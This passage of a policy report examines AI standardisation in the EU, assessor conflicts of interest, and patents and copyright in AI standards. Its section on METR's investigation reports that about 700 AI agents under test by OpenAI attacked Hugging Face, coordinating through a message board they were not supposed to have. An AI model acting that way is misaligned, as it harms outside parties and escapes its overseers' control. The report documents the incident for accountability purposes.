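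In January 2025, the Commission told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It pointed to its reviews of the drafts and to its observers on the committee, most of whom work in the unit that supervises the AI Act.

However, the Commission refused to extend the rules for its expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not law, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

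The objection about conflicts of interest is sound, but it is not a reason to refuse disclosure, because an engineer can name an employer and stay on the committee. The argument about drafts has a stronger legal basis. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted in April 2026 that the Court has ruled on access to finished standards but not on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. In practice, though, this means the public has a right to see a standard only when it is too late to influence it.

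Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still made several suggestions on transparency. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public.

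The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to be more open unless it finds a legal power to compel them. The Ombudsman clearly rejected the claim that the Commission neglects its duty of oversight. The decision leaves open whether the Court would accept a private committee's judgement about fundamental rights, because the Ombudsman examines how EU institutions behave, not whether a standard is lawful.

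### The standards bodies' defence

CEN and CENELEC reply that their process is already open. Anyone can ask to join through a national standards body, and anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. The committee also has a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which the organisations say goes beyond their usual practice.

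Standards committees also need people who build AI systems, because without them a committee could easily prescribe a test that no laboratory can run. The Commission adds that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part, since they are the main users of the standards.

Open membership does little for a small firm or charity that can't spare anyone to attend. The public enquiry is more useful to them, and EN 18286, the standard on quality management, shows that it can work. According to ETUC, the working group agreed unanimously on the draft in October 2025. The national bodies then voted it down, so people outside the working group were able to stop it.

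### Three years to the first standard

EN 18286 was also the first of the requested standards to be ready, and it took more than three years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission sends its first request, with a deadline of 30 April 2025 |
| June 2024 | Legislators adopt the final AI Act |
| 2025 | A new request moves the deadline to 31 August 2025 |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on the draft of EN 18286 |
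| 22 January 2026 | The public enquiry closes, and the draft fails |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

Almost 38 months passed between the Commission's request and the standard's adoption. The median for European standards is 28.5 months from the request, according to Kilian and colleagues, and the Commission's first deadline allowed only 23. The subject was also unusually difficult, and the law was not yet final when the Commission made the request.

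About 29 of the 38 months passed before the draft reached public enquiry, so voting was not the main cause of delay. Kilian and colleagues report that the committee struggled to agree on new projects and that general and sector-specific needs conflicted. The standards also depend on one another. For example, a rule on training data affects accuracy and bias, which other drafts cover. International standards could have saved time, but many did not fit the AI Act's aims.

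Whether three years is too slow depends on what the standard contains. A company's duty to keep records and investigate incidents does not change with every new model, so EN 18286 should age fairly well. A list of specific attacks chosen in 2023 would have been of little use to buyers by the time it came out. China's TC260 worked faster, but as a state committee it does not need the agreement of more than 30 national bodies.

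### The October 2025 shortcuts

On 30 September 2025, after the August deadline had passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC paused new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they told JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see these texts for information and final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without a formal vote. In that case, the committee would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

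Several members of JTC 21 warned that accelerating the drafts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The accelerated drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which involve some of the hardest judgements about fairness. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that every draft would still go to public enquiry. The committee's chair also took experts' concerns into account when drawing up a plan to carry out the measures.

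The small drafting group is easier to defend than the lack of a vote, because three hundred people cannot write a clause together and the working groups can still object to the result. Its weakness is that it includes only experts who are already active, and these are more likely to come from organisations that can spare them for the work.

Postponing the comments is a bigger risk. If EN 18286 had passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could have published it and left all 1,288 comments on the draft for the next edition. The Commission could still have refused to cite it, but a citation would have given companies legal protection for following a standard with unanswered criticisms.

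The measures have not met the boards' goal of having the standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission again stressed the urgency of the overdue work at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. EN 18286 needed a formal vote after all, and the cybersecurity standard is not due until January 2027. The postponement of the high-risk rules has removed much of the urgency that justified the shortcuts, so the committee now has time to answer comments before it publishes.

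### NIST's zero drafts

In the United States, NIST has tried to save time at the start of the process. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which its staff collect ideas from the public, write an early text and offer it to a standards body, which can change or reject it. Anyone can comment on a zero draft without joining a committee, whereas the European drafting group works on confidential documents.

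NIST has published outlines for two zero drafts, one on documenting datasets and models and the other on testing and evaluating AI. Neither appears to have led to a published standard so far, so there is no good evidence that the method saves time. In principle it targets the right stage, since most of the delay to EN 18286 came before the enquiry. But a zero draft still has to go through the standards body's votes and comment periods, which take months. It also lets one government agency propose a standard's structure first, and later participants may find that structure hard to change.

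### How to tell whether speed does harm

Nobody appears to have measured whether faster drafting makes AI standards worse. The JTC 21 members who objected predicted harm, which CEN and CENELEC expected the enquiry to prevent.

The six accelerated drafts offer a way to test whether speed lowers quality. If it does, they should attract more serious technical comments for their length than the other drafts, need correction sooner, or lead the Commission to refuse or restrict their citation more often. Laboratories could also apply the same clause to the same system and compare their verdicts. A difference between the accelerated drafts and the others would not prove that the drafting group was at fault, because the boards chose these drafts for being late, and they may have been late because their subjects are hard.

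A sign of lost legitimacy might be that consumer groups, unions and small firms make fewer changes to the text than before, or that national bodies vote against drafts because of how the group wrote them. Formal objections from member states or the European Parliament would be a stronger sign. To check any of this, researchers would need records of who proposed each change and whether the committee accepted it, but CEN and CENELEC keep those records confidential.

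## Who pays and checks the assessor

Someone has to check honestly whether a system meets a standard. The AI Act leaves this to the provider for most high-risk systems, while other schemes use a laboratory, a government institute or an auditor. An outside assessor who depends on the company for the next contract may be no more reliable than the company itself, so it matters who chooses assessors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work.

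### When self-assessment is enough

A developer knows its system better than any outside assessor does. The engineers who built the hiring program know which data they left out and which tests gave odd results, and they can test a new version on the day they finish it. An outside laboratory first has to learn how the system works, and its fees may be more than a start-up can afford. If every high-risk system needed an outside assessor, the backlog would delay harmless products as well as dangerous ones.

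A company that assesses its own AI system has a conflict of interest, because it profits from a pass. If its engineers find a fault three days before launch, the managers who decide whether the fault is serious will also have to explain any delay to investors. An outside assessor with no stake in the result can report the fault without that pressure.

Self-assessment is therefore easiest to defend where faults show up quickly and the customer can complain, as with a chatbot that misquotes a tariff. It is much harder to defend for the hiring program, because a qualified applicant the program rejects will probably never learn of the mistake. Replacing the company's engineers with an outside firm helps only if that firm has no stake in the result, but companies usually choose and pay their own assessors.

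### The Gujarat trial

The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies lose that choice. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm, which the plant hired and paid. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

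The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
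4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors had favoured figures just below the limit, as their readings for airborne particles show:

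| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Some auditors clearly kept cheating. But audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants assigned to them than at their other plants, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

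Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it just above the limit.

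The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks achieve little if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, higher pay achieves little if nobody checks the work, and an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover sampling will skimp on it.

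### What carries over to AI

Almost the same incentive exists in AI evaluation, because a developer that chooses its evaluator can avoid those known for reporting bad news, just as a dye works could. The trial also shows that certification and limits on repeat business, which many proposals for AI audits rely on, can leave that incentive in place.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI systems. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later, and a large difference between the readings is suspicious. But a second tester who breaks a chatbot that the first tester passed may just be a better attacker, so a bonus for agreement could penalize skill. AI back-checks would work better on questions that two honest people should agree on, such as whether the logged attacks give the same results on the same saved version, or whether the screening software covers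 all traffic.

Random assignment also needs enough competent firms. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. Qualified AI auditors are so scarce that a developer might be able to guess which firm it would get. An auditor also needs time to learn how a large AI company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients.

The effect on pollution is the least certain to carry over to AI, because it depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders, and the White House accord on outside auditors has no penalties. Honest reports might still influence customers and insurers, but the trial gives no reason to expect that accurate audits alone would change developers' conduct.

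### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes delegate approval work to the company they regulate because it has the engineers. At Boeing, the FAA relied on authorised representatives, whom AirInsight describes as Boeing employees with special permission to check designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf.

The assessors of the 737 MAX lacked independence from their employer and a reliable way to take bad news to the regulator. In 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes, but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found several such cases. It also found that Boeing had withheld a simulator result in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, when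 federal guidelines assumed four.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. The inspector general found that the arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent, and that the FAA did not fully understand the company's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

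Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months proved that the rules were broken. The case is a warning for AI companies' internal safety teams. The accord has them report to a committee of independent board members, which is better than reporting only to the managers who want to launch, but a regulator would hear of a problem only if the company chose to pass it on.

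### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that carried the CE mark. PIP itself had appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system for the European certificate, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). In 2010, the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

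The missing safeguards here were surprise visits and tests of the product itself. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case in 2017. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the judgment, notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. An auditor who visits by appointment and reads the documents the company provides is unlikely to find such evidence.

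The case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's medical device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not specify that any must be unannounced.

Surprise checks should be easier for AI than for implants. An assessor can open an ordinary customer account, run the tests again and compare the results with those from the version the developer supplied. This would catch a developer that gave its assessor a safer model than its customers get, but it would not reveal what the developer does with models it keeps for internal use.

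### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have. OpenAI let METR investigate how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

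The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious the breach was, how well the company had investigated it or what it planned to change. They also left out agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

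OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the work's scope and terms. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed the credits to run AI agents, which had to do most of the reading because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but was not confident it would have spotted any.

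METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies or their employees, and uses significant amounts of free tokens. The investigators wrote that METR also depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said these concerns had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

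The credits in Stan's headline are probably a smaller problem than OpenAI's control over the questions, the data and future access. METR spent the credits on the investigation and cannot pay salaries with them. The transcripts OpenAI first selected contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After METR pointed this out in its drafts, OpenAI supplied a set that captured over 90% of the activity on the message board. This reflects well on both organisations, but METR had no power to make OpenAI supply the fuller set.

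OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour. That is accurate, but the work was not an audit of the company. METR made a similar distinction in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which says it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Six remedies for conflicts of interest

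The six designs for AI security use these remedies very unevenly:

| Remedy | What it changes | Which designs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The company no longer pays its assessor directly | None for private assessors; a proposal exists for audits of AI developers. Among the safety-critical industries, device makers' fees help fund the FDA's own reviews |
| Random or neutral assignment | The company cannot shop for a lenient assessor | None so far; part of the same proposal |
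| Accreditation | Someone checks the assessor's competence and impartiality | The EU, for notified bodies; Common Criteria, for laboratories; developer audits, under California's SB 813 |
| Liability | A careless assessor may have to pay damages | The EU, which generally requires notified bodies to carry insurance |
| Publication duties | Outsiders can compare and challenge results | Common Criteria, for certification reports; aviation, for accident investigations. The UK publishes some test results by choice |
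| Government re-testing | Officials check the company's results for themselves | China, before launch; the UK, by agreement with developers; the EU, mostly after a product is on sale |

The American scheme for frontier models avoids the commercial conflict of interest altogether, because government officials do the testing, though in secret.

Accreditation is the most common remedy, but it has a poor record on its own. Gujarat's auditors were certified, TÜV Rheinland was a designated notified body and the FAA had authorised Boeing's representatives. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but it does little to restrain a competent firm that wants to please its client. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

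Liability is a slow and uncertain check on assessors. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable to PIP's victims in 2013, while German courts rejected similar claims. The Court of Justice confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of devices but left liability to national law, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017). An AI auditor in the EU would face similar uncertainty, and a small firm might leave the market rather than accept the risk.

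Disclosure is easy and would help immediately. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Readers would then learn, for example, whether a firm had helped to design the controls it was assessing. METR's report shows how useful such disclosure can be, since its critics took most of their evidence from the report itself.

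Only the clearinghouse proposal comes close to the Gujarat package. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to audits. The fees would be voluntary, which is a weakness because developers with the most to hide have the least reason to opt in. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no report in a given year, although some of these had closed or were not eligible.

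A government institute such as Britain's could do the back-checks by repeating part of a random fifth of all audits, and the accreditation body could suspend firms whose findings the repeat tests contradicted. The officials doing the re-testing would also need to be independent, since the House committee's staff blamed the FAA's failures on its closeness to Boeing.

Cost is the main obstacle. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, but METR's credits alone would have paid for the reforms at about 300 plants.

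## Patents and copyright in AI standards

Besides paying its assessor, a company that follows a standard has to buy the text if the standards body sells it, and may have to pay for a licence from anyone whose patented invention the standard requires. Some AI standards also contain copyright rules on which books, pictures and web pages a developer may use to train a model.

### Standard-essential patents

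A standard-essential patent covers something a company must do to follow a standard. For example, every 5G phone has to encode its signals as the 5G standard specifies. If someone holds a patent on that encoding, every company that makes 5G phones needs a licence.

Before the committee chose the encoding, the patent holder was competing with rival methods and could not have charged much. Once manufacturers have designed their phones and networks around the encoding, the holder can charge for the cost of switching as well as for the invention, which economists call hold-up.

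ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, try to prevent hold-up with a common patent policy. As the ITU sets it out, anyone who takes part in the drafting should report any relevant patent or pending application they know of, whether it is their own or someone else's. The holder then files a declaration that chooses one of three options:

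1. It will license the patent free of charge to everyone, without discrimination and on otherwise reasonable terms.
2. It will license the patent to everyone, without discrimination and on reasonable terms, but may charge for it.
3. It will do neither, in which case the standard may not include anything that depends on the patent.

The second option is usually called FRAND, for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The holder can't add conditions to the form. The three organisations don't check whether a patent is valid or take part in price negotiations.

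Under the first two options, the holder doesn't have to identify its patents. The ITU's declaration form lists this information as "desired but not required", and makes it compulsory only for a holder that refuses to license. A manufacturer may therefore know that a company has promised licences without knowing which patents they cover or at what price. If the holder sells a patent, it must bind the buyer to the same promise, which protects manufacturers. But a patent holder that didn't take part in the committee may have made no promise at all.

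### FRAND or royalty-free

Companies that earn money from patents, such as Ericsson and Qualcomm, defend FRAND by arguing that research is expensive and that inventors might keep their best work out of standards if standards bodies insisted on free licences. FRAND promises also have some legal force. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company that has promised FRAND terms can break competition law if it seeks a sales ban without first warning the alleged infringer and offering it a licence on those terms.

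The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, expects members of its working groups to license essential patents free of charge. Supporters point out that a start-up can't negotiate with dozens of patent holders, and that volunteers who give software away have no revenue to pay a royalty on each copy.

Royalties can also add up to more than the profit on a product. Suppose a company makes a €200 thermostat with a voice assistant, and 30 companies hold patents essential to a standard it uses. If each asks for 0.5% of the price, or €1, the total is €30, or 15%. A manufacturer that used to earn €20 on each thermostat would now lose €10. No holder has much reason to ask for less, because each would bear only a small part of the lost sales if the thermostat became too expensive. If the holders formed a patent pool, which offers one licence for many companies' patents, and charged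 5% in total, they would share €10, or about 33 cents each. China's 2017 AI plan encouraged such pools.

An American judge made a similar calculation in *Microsoft v. Motorola* (2013). At least 92 organisations held patents essential to Wi-Fi. Motorola wanted at least 1.15% of the price of each Xbox, and if every organisation had charged that much, the royalties for Wi-Fi alone would have exceeded the price of the console. The judge set Motorola's royalty at about 3.5 cents per Xbox.

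How often this happens outside court is disputed. Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett estimated in 2014, largely from published demands and court awards, that royalties on a $400 smartphone could exceed $120. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki later estimated that phone makers had actually paid about 3.4% of the value of their phones in 2016. The second figure is a better guide to costs, because companies bargain over published rates and swap licences. But an average is little help in estimating what a small newcomer with no patents to swap would pay.

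### Which AI standards involve patents

Patents matter most where products have to exchange data in exactly the same format. For instance, ISO/IEC 15938-17 specifies how to compress a trained neural network so that sending it to phones or cars takes less data. The receiving device must decode the compressed file in the prescribed way, so nobody can comply with the standard while avoiding a patent on that decoding method.

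Video coding shows what can go wrong. After the HEVC standard came out in 2013, manufacturers faced three patent pools and patent holders outside them. Partly in response, Amazon, Google, Netflix and others developed a royalty-free alternative, AV1, and released it in 2018. Sisvel then offered licences, on behalf of patent holders outside the group, for patents it said AV1 needed. AV1's developers couldn't settle those claims with their own free licences.

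The same issues arise in telecoms, because recent versions of the 5G standards use machine learning to manage radio signals, and the industry's patent holders generally license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

Patent issues rarely arise with management system standards. A company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 in its own way, without using a patented invention, so the energy supplier with the billing chatbot is unlikely to owe a royalty for following either. Standards bodies still protect themselves. The preface to China's GB/T 45654-2025, for example, warns that some of the standard's contents may be patented and disclaims any duty to identify which.

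Patents could become a harder problem for security tests. If a standard prescribed one company's patented attack program or watermark, every laboratory or developer using it would need a licence. Committees can usually avoid this by stating what a test must achieve instead of how to run it. This is harder for tests of resistance to manipulation, because the result means little unless the standard also specifies the attacker.

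### Licences for agent protocols

Protocols for AI agents also need everyone to use the same format, but their developers have mostly chosen open-source licences over FRAND. These are the protocols that the US government's AI Agent Standards Initiative wants to encourage. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in 2024. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to each other, in 2025, and OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases the same year. Their terms differ mainly on patents:

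| Terms | Text and code | Patents | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | Anyone can copy and change them | No express licence | MCP at its launch |
| Apache 2.0 licence | The same, with a notice of changes | Contributors license the patents their contributions need, free of charge | A2A; Agentic Commerce Protocol; newer contributions to MCP |
| W3C patent policy | Free to read | Working group members license essential patents free of charge, except any they exclude by a deadline | Web standards |
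| Common patent policy, second option | ISO and IEC usually sell the text | FRAND, usually with royalties | Video coding |

MCP's move towards Apache 2.0 gives companies more protection against patent claims. Under the MIT licence, a contributor could publish part of the protocol and later claim that its users infringed the contributor's patent, although a court might decide that the licence implied permission. Apache 2.0 prevents most such claims because each contributor grants users a patent licence. Anyone who files a patent suit over the licensed work loses that patent licence, which discourages such suits.

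Apache 2.0, however, was written for software, and its patent licence covers "the Work" to which people contributed. The licence clearly covers a bank that uses the published A2A code, but it may not cover one that writes its own program from the specification, because that program might not count as part of the Work. The W3C policy covers anyone who implements the standard, so it is better suited to a protocol with many independent versions. Neither the licence nor the policy binds companies that took no part in developing the specification.

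### What is known about patent policies

The evidence on patent policies comes from older technologies. In 2007, VITA, a small American body for computer hardware standards, began requiring members to state their maximum royalties before a vote. Jorge Contreras studied the rule and found no sign that it reduced the number of standards or slowed their development. This is encouraging, but VITA is much smaller than the committees that write phone or video standards.

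In 2015 the IEEE, a larger engineering body, limited patent holders' use of sales bans and changed its guidance on calculating royalties. Several big patent holders refused to give licensing assurances on the new terms, and the IEEE softened its policy from 2023. Researchers still disagree about whether companies contributed less to its standards between the two changes.

Declarations are also a poor measure of how many patents are essential to a standard. Goodman and Myers found in 2005 that only about a fifth of the patent families declared essential to 3G phones were essential. A public register with independent checks of a sample of patents would have produced better data. The European Commission proposed one in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

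No comparable study of AI standards appears to exist. Nobody has shown, for example, whether free patent licences helped MCP and A2A spread, or whether companies adopted these protocols because large developers already supported them. Researchers could compare protocols with similar backers but different licences, once enough exist.

### Why standards bodies sell the text

A standards body pays staff to organise meetings, edit drafts, run votes and keep old standards up to date, but it doesn't pay the experts who write the standards, who usually work for other organisations. In Europe, contributors assign the exploitation rights in their text to CEN and CENELEC for the benefit of the national standards bodies, which sell the finished standards. According to the European Commission, contributors can still use their own material elsewhere if this doesn't harm the use of the joint text.

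Standards bodies argue that selling standards keeps them independent. If governments paid for everything, they could decide which standards to fund, and if membership fees covered the costs, small organisations might have to leave. The companies that buy a standard are also the ones that profit from it.

Critics reply that the public has already paid for the standards through grants and the time of publicly employed experts, and that people should not have to buy the rules that apply to them. They can also point to ETSI, which gives its standards away and relies heavily on membership fees. But that model may be hard to copy, because some of ETSI's largest members earn royalties from the patents in its telecoms standards, and a phone maker can owe these royalties on every phone it sells.

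### The Public.Resource.Org judgment

In 2018 two non-profits, the American Public.Resource.Org, which publishes legal texts, and the Irish Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards. Three covered toys and one covered nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

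In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that citizens must be able to find out what the law requires. This created an overriding public interest in disclosure, so the Commission had to release the four standards. The Advocate General had suggested that standards have no copyright, but the Court did not adopt that view. Someone who gets a standard this way can read it but still needs permission to republish or sell it.

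The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards on request once it has cited them in the Official Journal. In late 2024 ISO and IEC challenged in the General Court a decision to release standards that incorporate their texts. This matters for AI because European committees adopt many international standards, and ISO and IEC lose sales if the European edition is free.

For the AI Act, this so far covers only EN 18286, which anyone should now be able to request. The public can read the drafts on cybersecurity, data and bias only during public enquiry.

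The case for selling standards is weakest for harmonised ones. A company can pass the price on to its customers, but a job applicant who wants to know what tests a hiring program had to pass has no way to recover it. If standards bodies released only the cited standards for free, they could still sell the rest of their catalogue. They would lose some revenue, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much for the AI standards.

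### Copyright rules in China's standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the full text of GB/T 45654-2025, addresses copyright mainly by requiring providers to keep records and respect refusals. A provider may not collect web pages whose owners have forbidden it, for example in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs ("crawlers") should not visit. If a dataset consists of links, the provider must treat the linked pages as data it collected itself, so the same rule applies.

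The provider must also put someone in charge of intellectual property, accept complaints, and warn users about the risks of using generated content. An assessor interviews that person, reads the logs, and enters test questions to see how the service deals with possible infringement.

CSET's introduction to its translation describes the standard as excluding copyrighted works from training data unless the developer has explicit permission. The standard's own text is less strict. It forbids infringement of others' "lawful intellectual property rights", but whether training on a published novel without permission infringes those rights depends on Chinese copyright law.

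The check for forbidden pages is also weak because it covers only 100 items. Finding no forbidden pages in a sample of that size shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of all the items were forbidden. In a collection of ten million web pages, nearly 300,000 could still be forbidden.

### The legal basis for opting out in the EU

EU law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not objected. Under the 2019 copyright directive, the objection must be made expressly and in an appropriate way, "such as machine-readable means" for content online (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019). The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these objections. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European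 Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) adds that developers need permission from rightsholders who have opted out.

It is still uncertain how this exception applies to AI training. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, has sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the case has reached the Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It still discusses them, and finds that training involves copying but that the exception does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm rightsholders. The opinion does not bind the Court.

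### The IETF's work on opt-outs

Developers can comply with an opt-out automatically only if their crawlers can read it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards and publishes them free of charge, has had a working group on machine-readable opt-outs since early 2025. One of the group's drafts defines the choices a website can express, and another explains how to attach them to content, including through robots.txt.

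*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the latest vocabulary draft, has only two categories. "AI model training" means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. "Search" means helping users find the original, with a link to it and without AI summaries. The energy supplier could allow search engines to list its help pages but disallow training on them by writing "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one normally applies. If there is no statement, the preference is unknown, and the draft does not tell developers what to do.

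Expressing a preference does not force anyone to follow it. Keller and Thomson state that whether a developer follows a preference is outside the scope of their draft, and that preferences "are not a security mechanism".

The group moved its target for submitting both drafts for publication from August 2025 to August 2026, according to its official page, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. A formal last call for objections ended without consensus, and by March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms, according to IETF minutes (2026). The August draft still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

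*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group is close to agreeing on definitions of training and search. It remains divided over uses after training, such as when a chatbot looks up a news article to answer a question. Publishers care a lot about this use because a reader who gets the answer from the chatbot may never visit their site.

### A shared signal outside the standards process

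At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, had proposed it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. A website adds a few lines to robots.txt that apply to AI training in general instead of to a named crawler. Currently, website owners have to list each company's crawler and update the list whenever a new one appears.

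The signal uses the existing robots.txt format, so many current crawlers could read it soon. All four companies have promised to support it by 2027. Cooper writes that if website owners can be convinced to use the signal, it may become the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides. According to OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, the step is voluntary and the company's existing controls remain in place.

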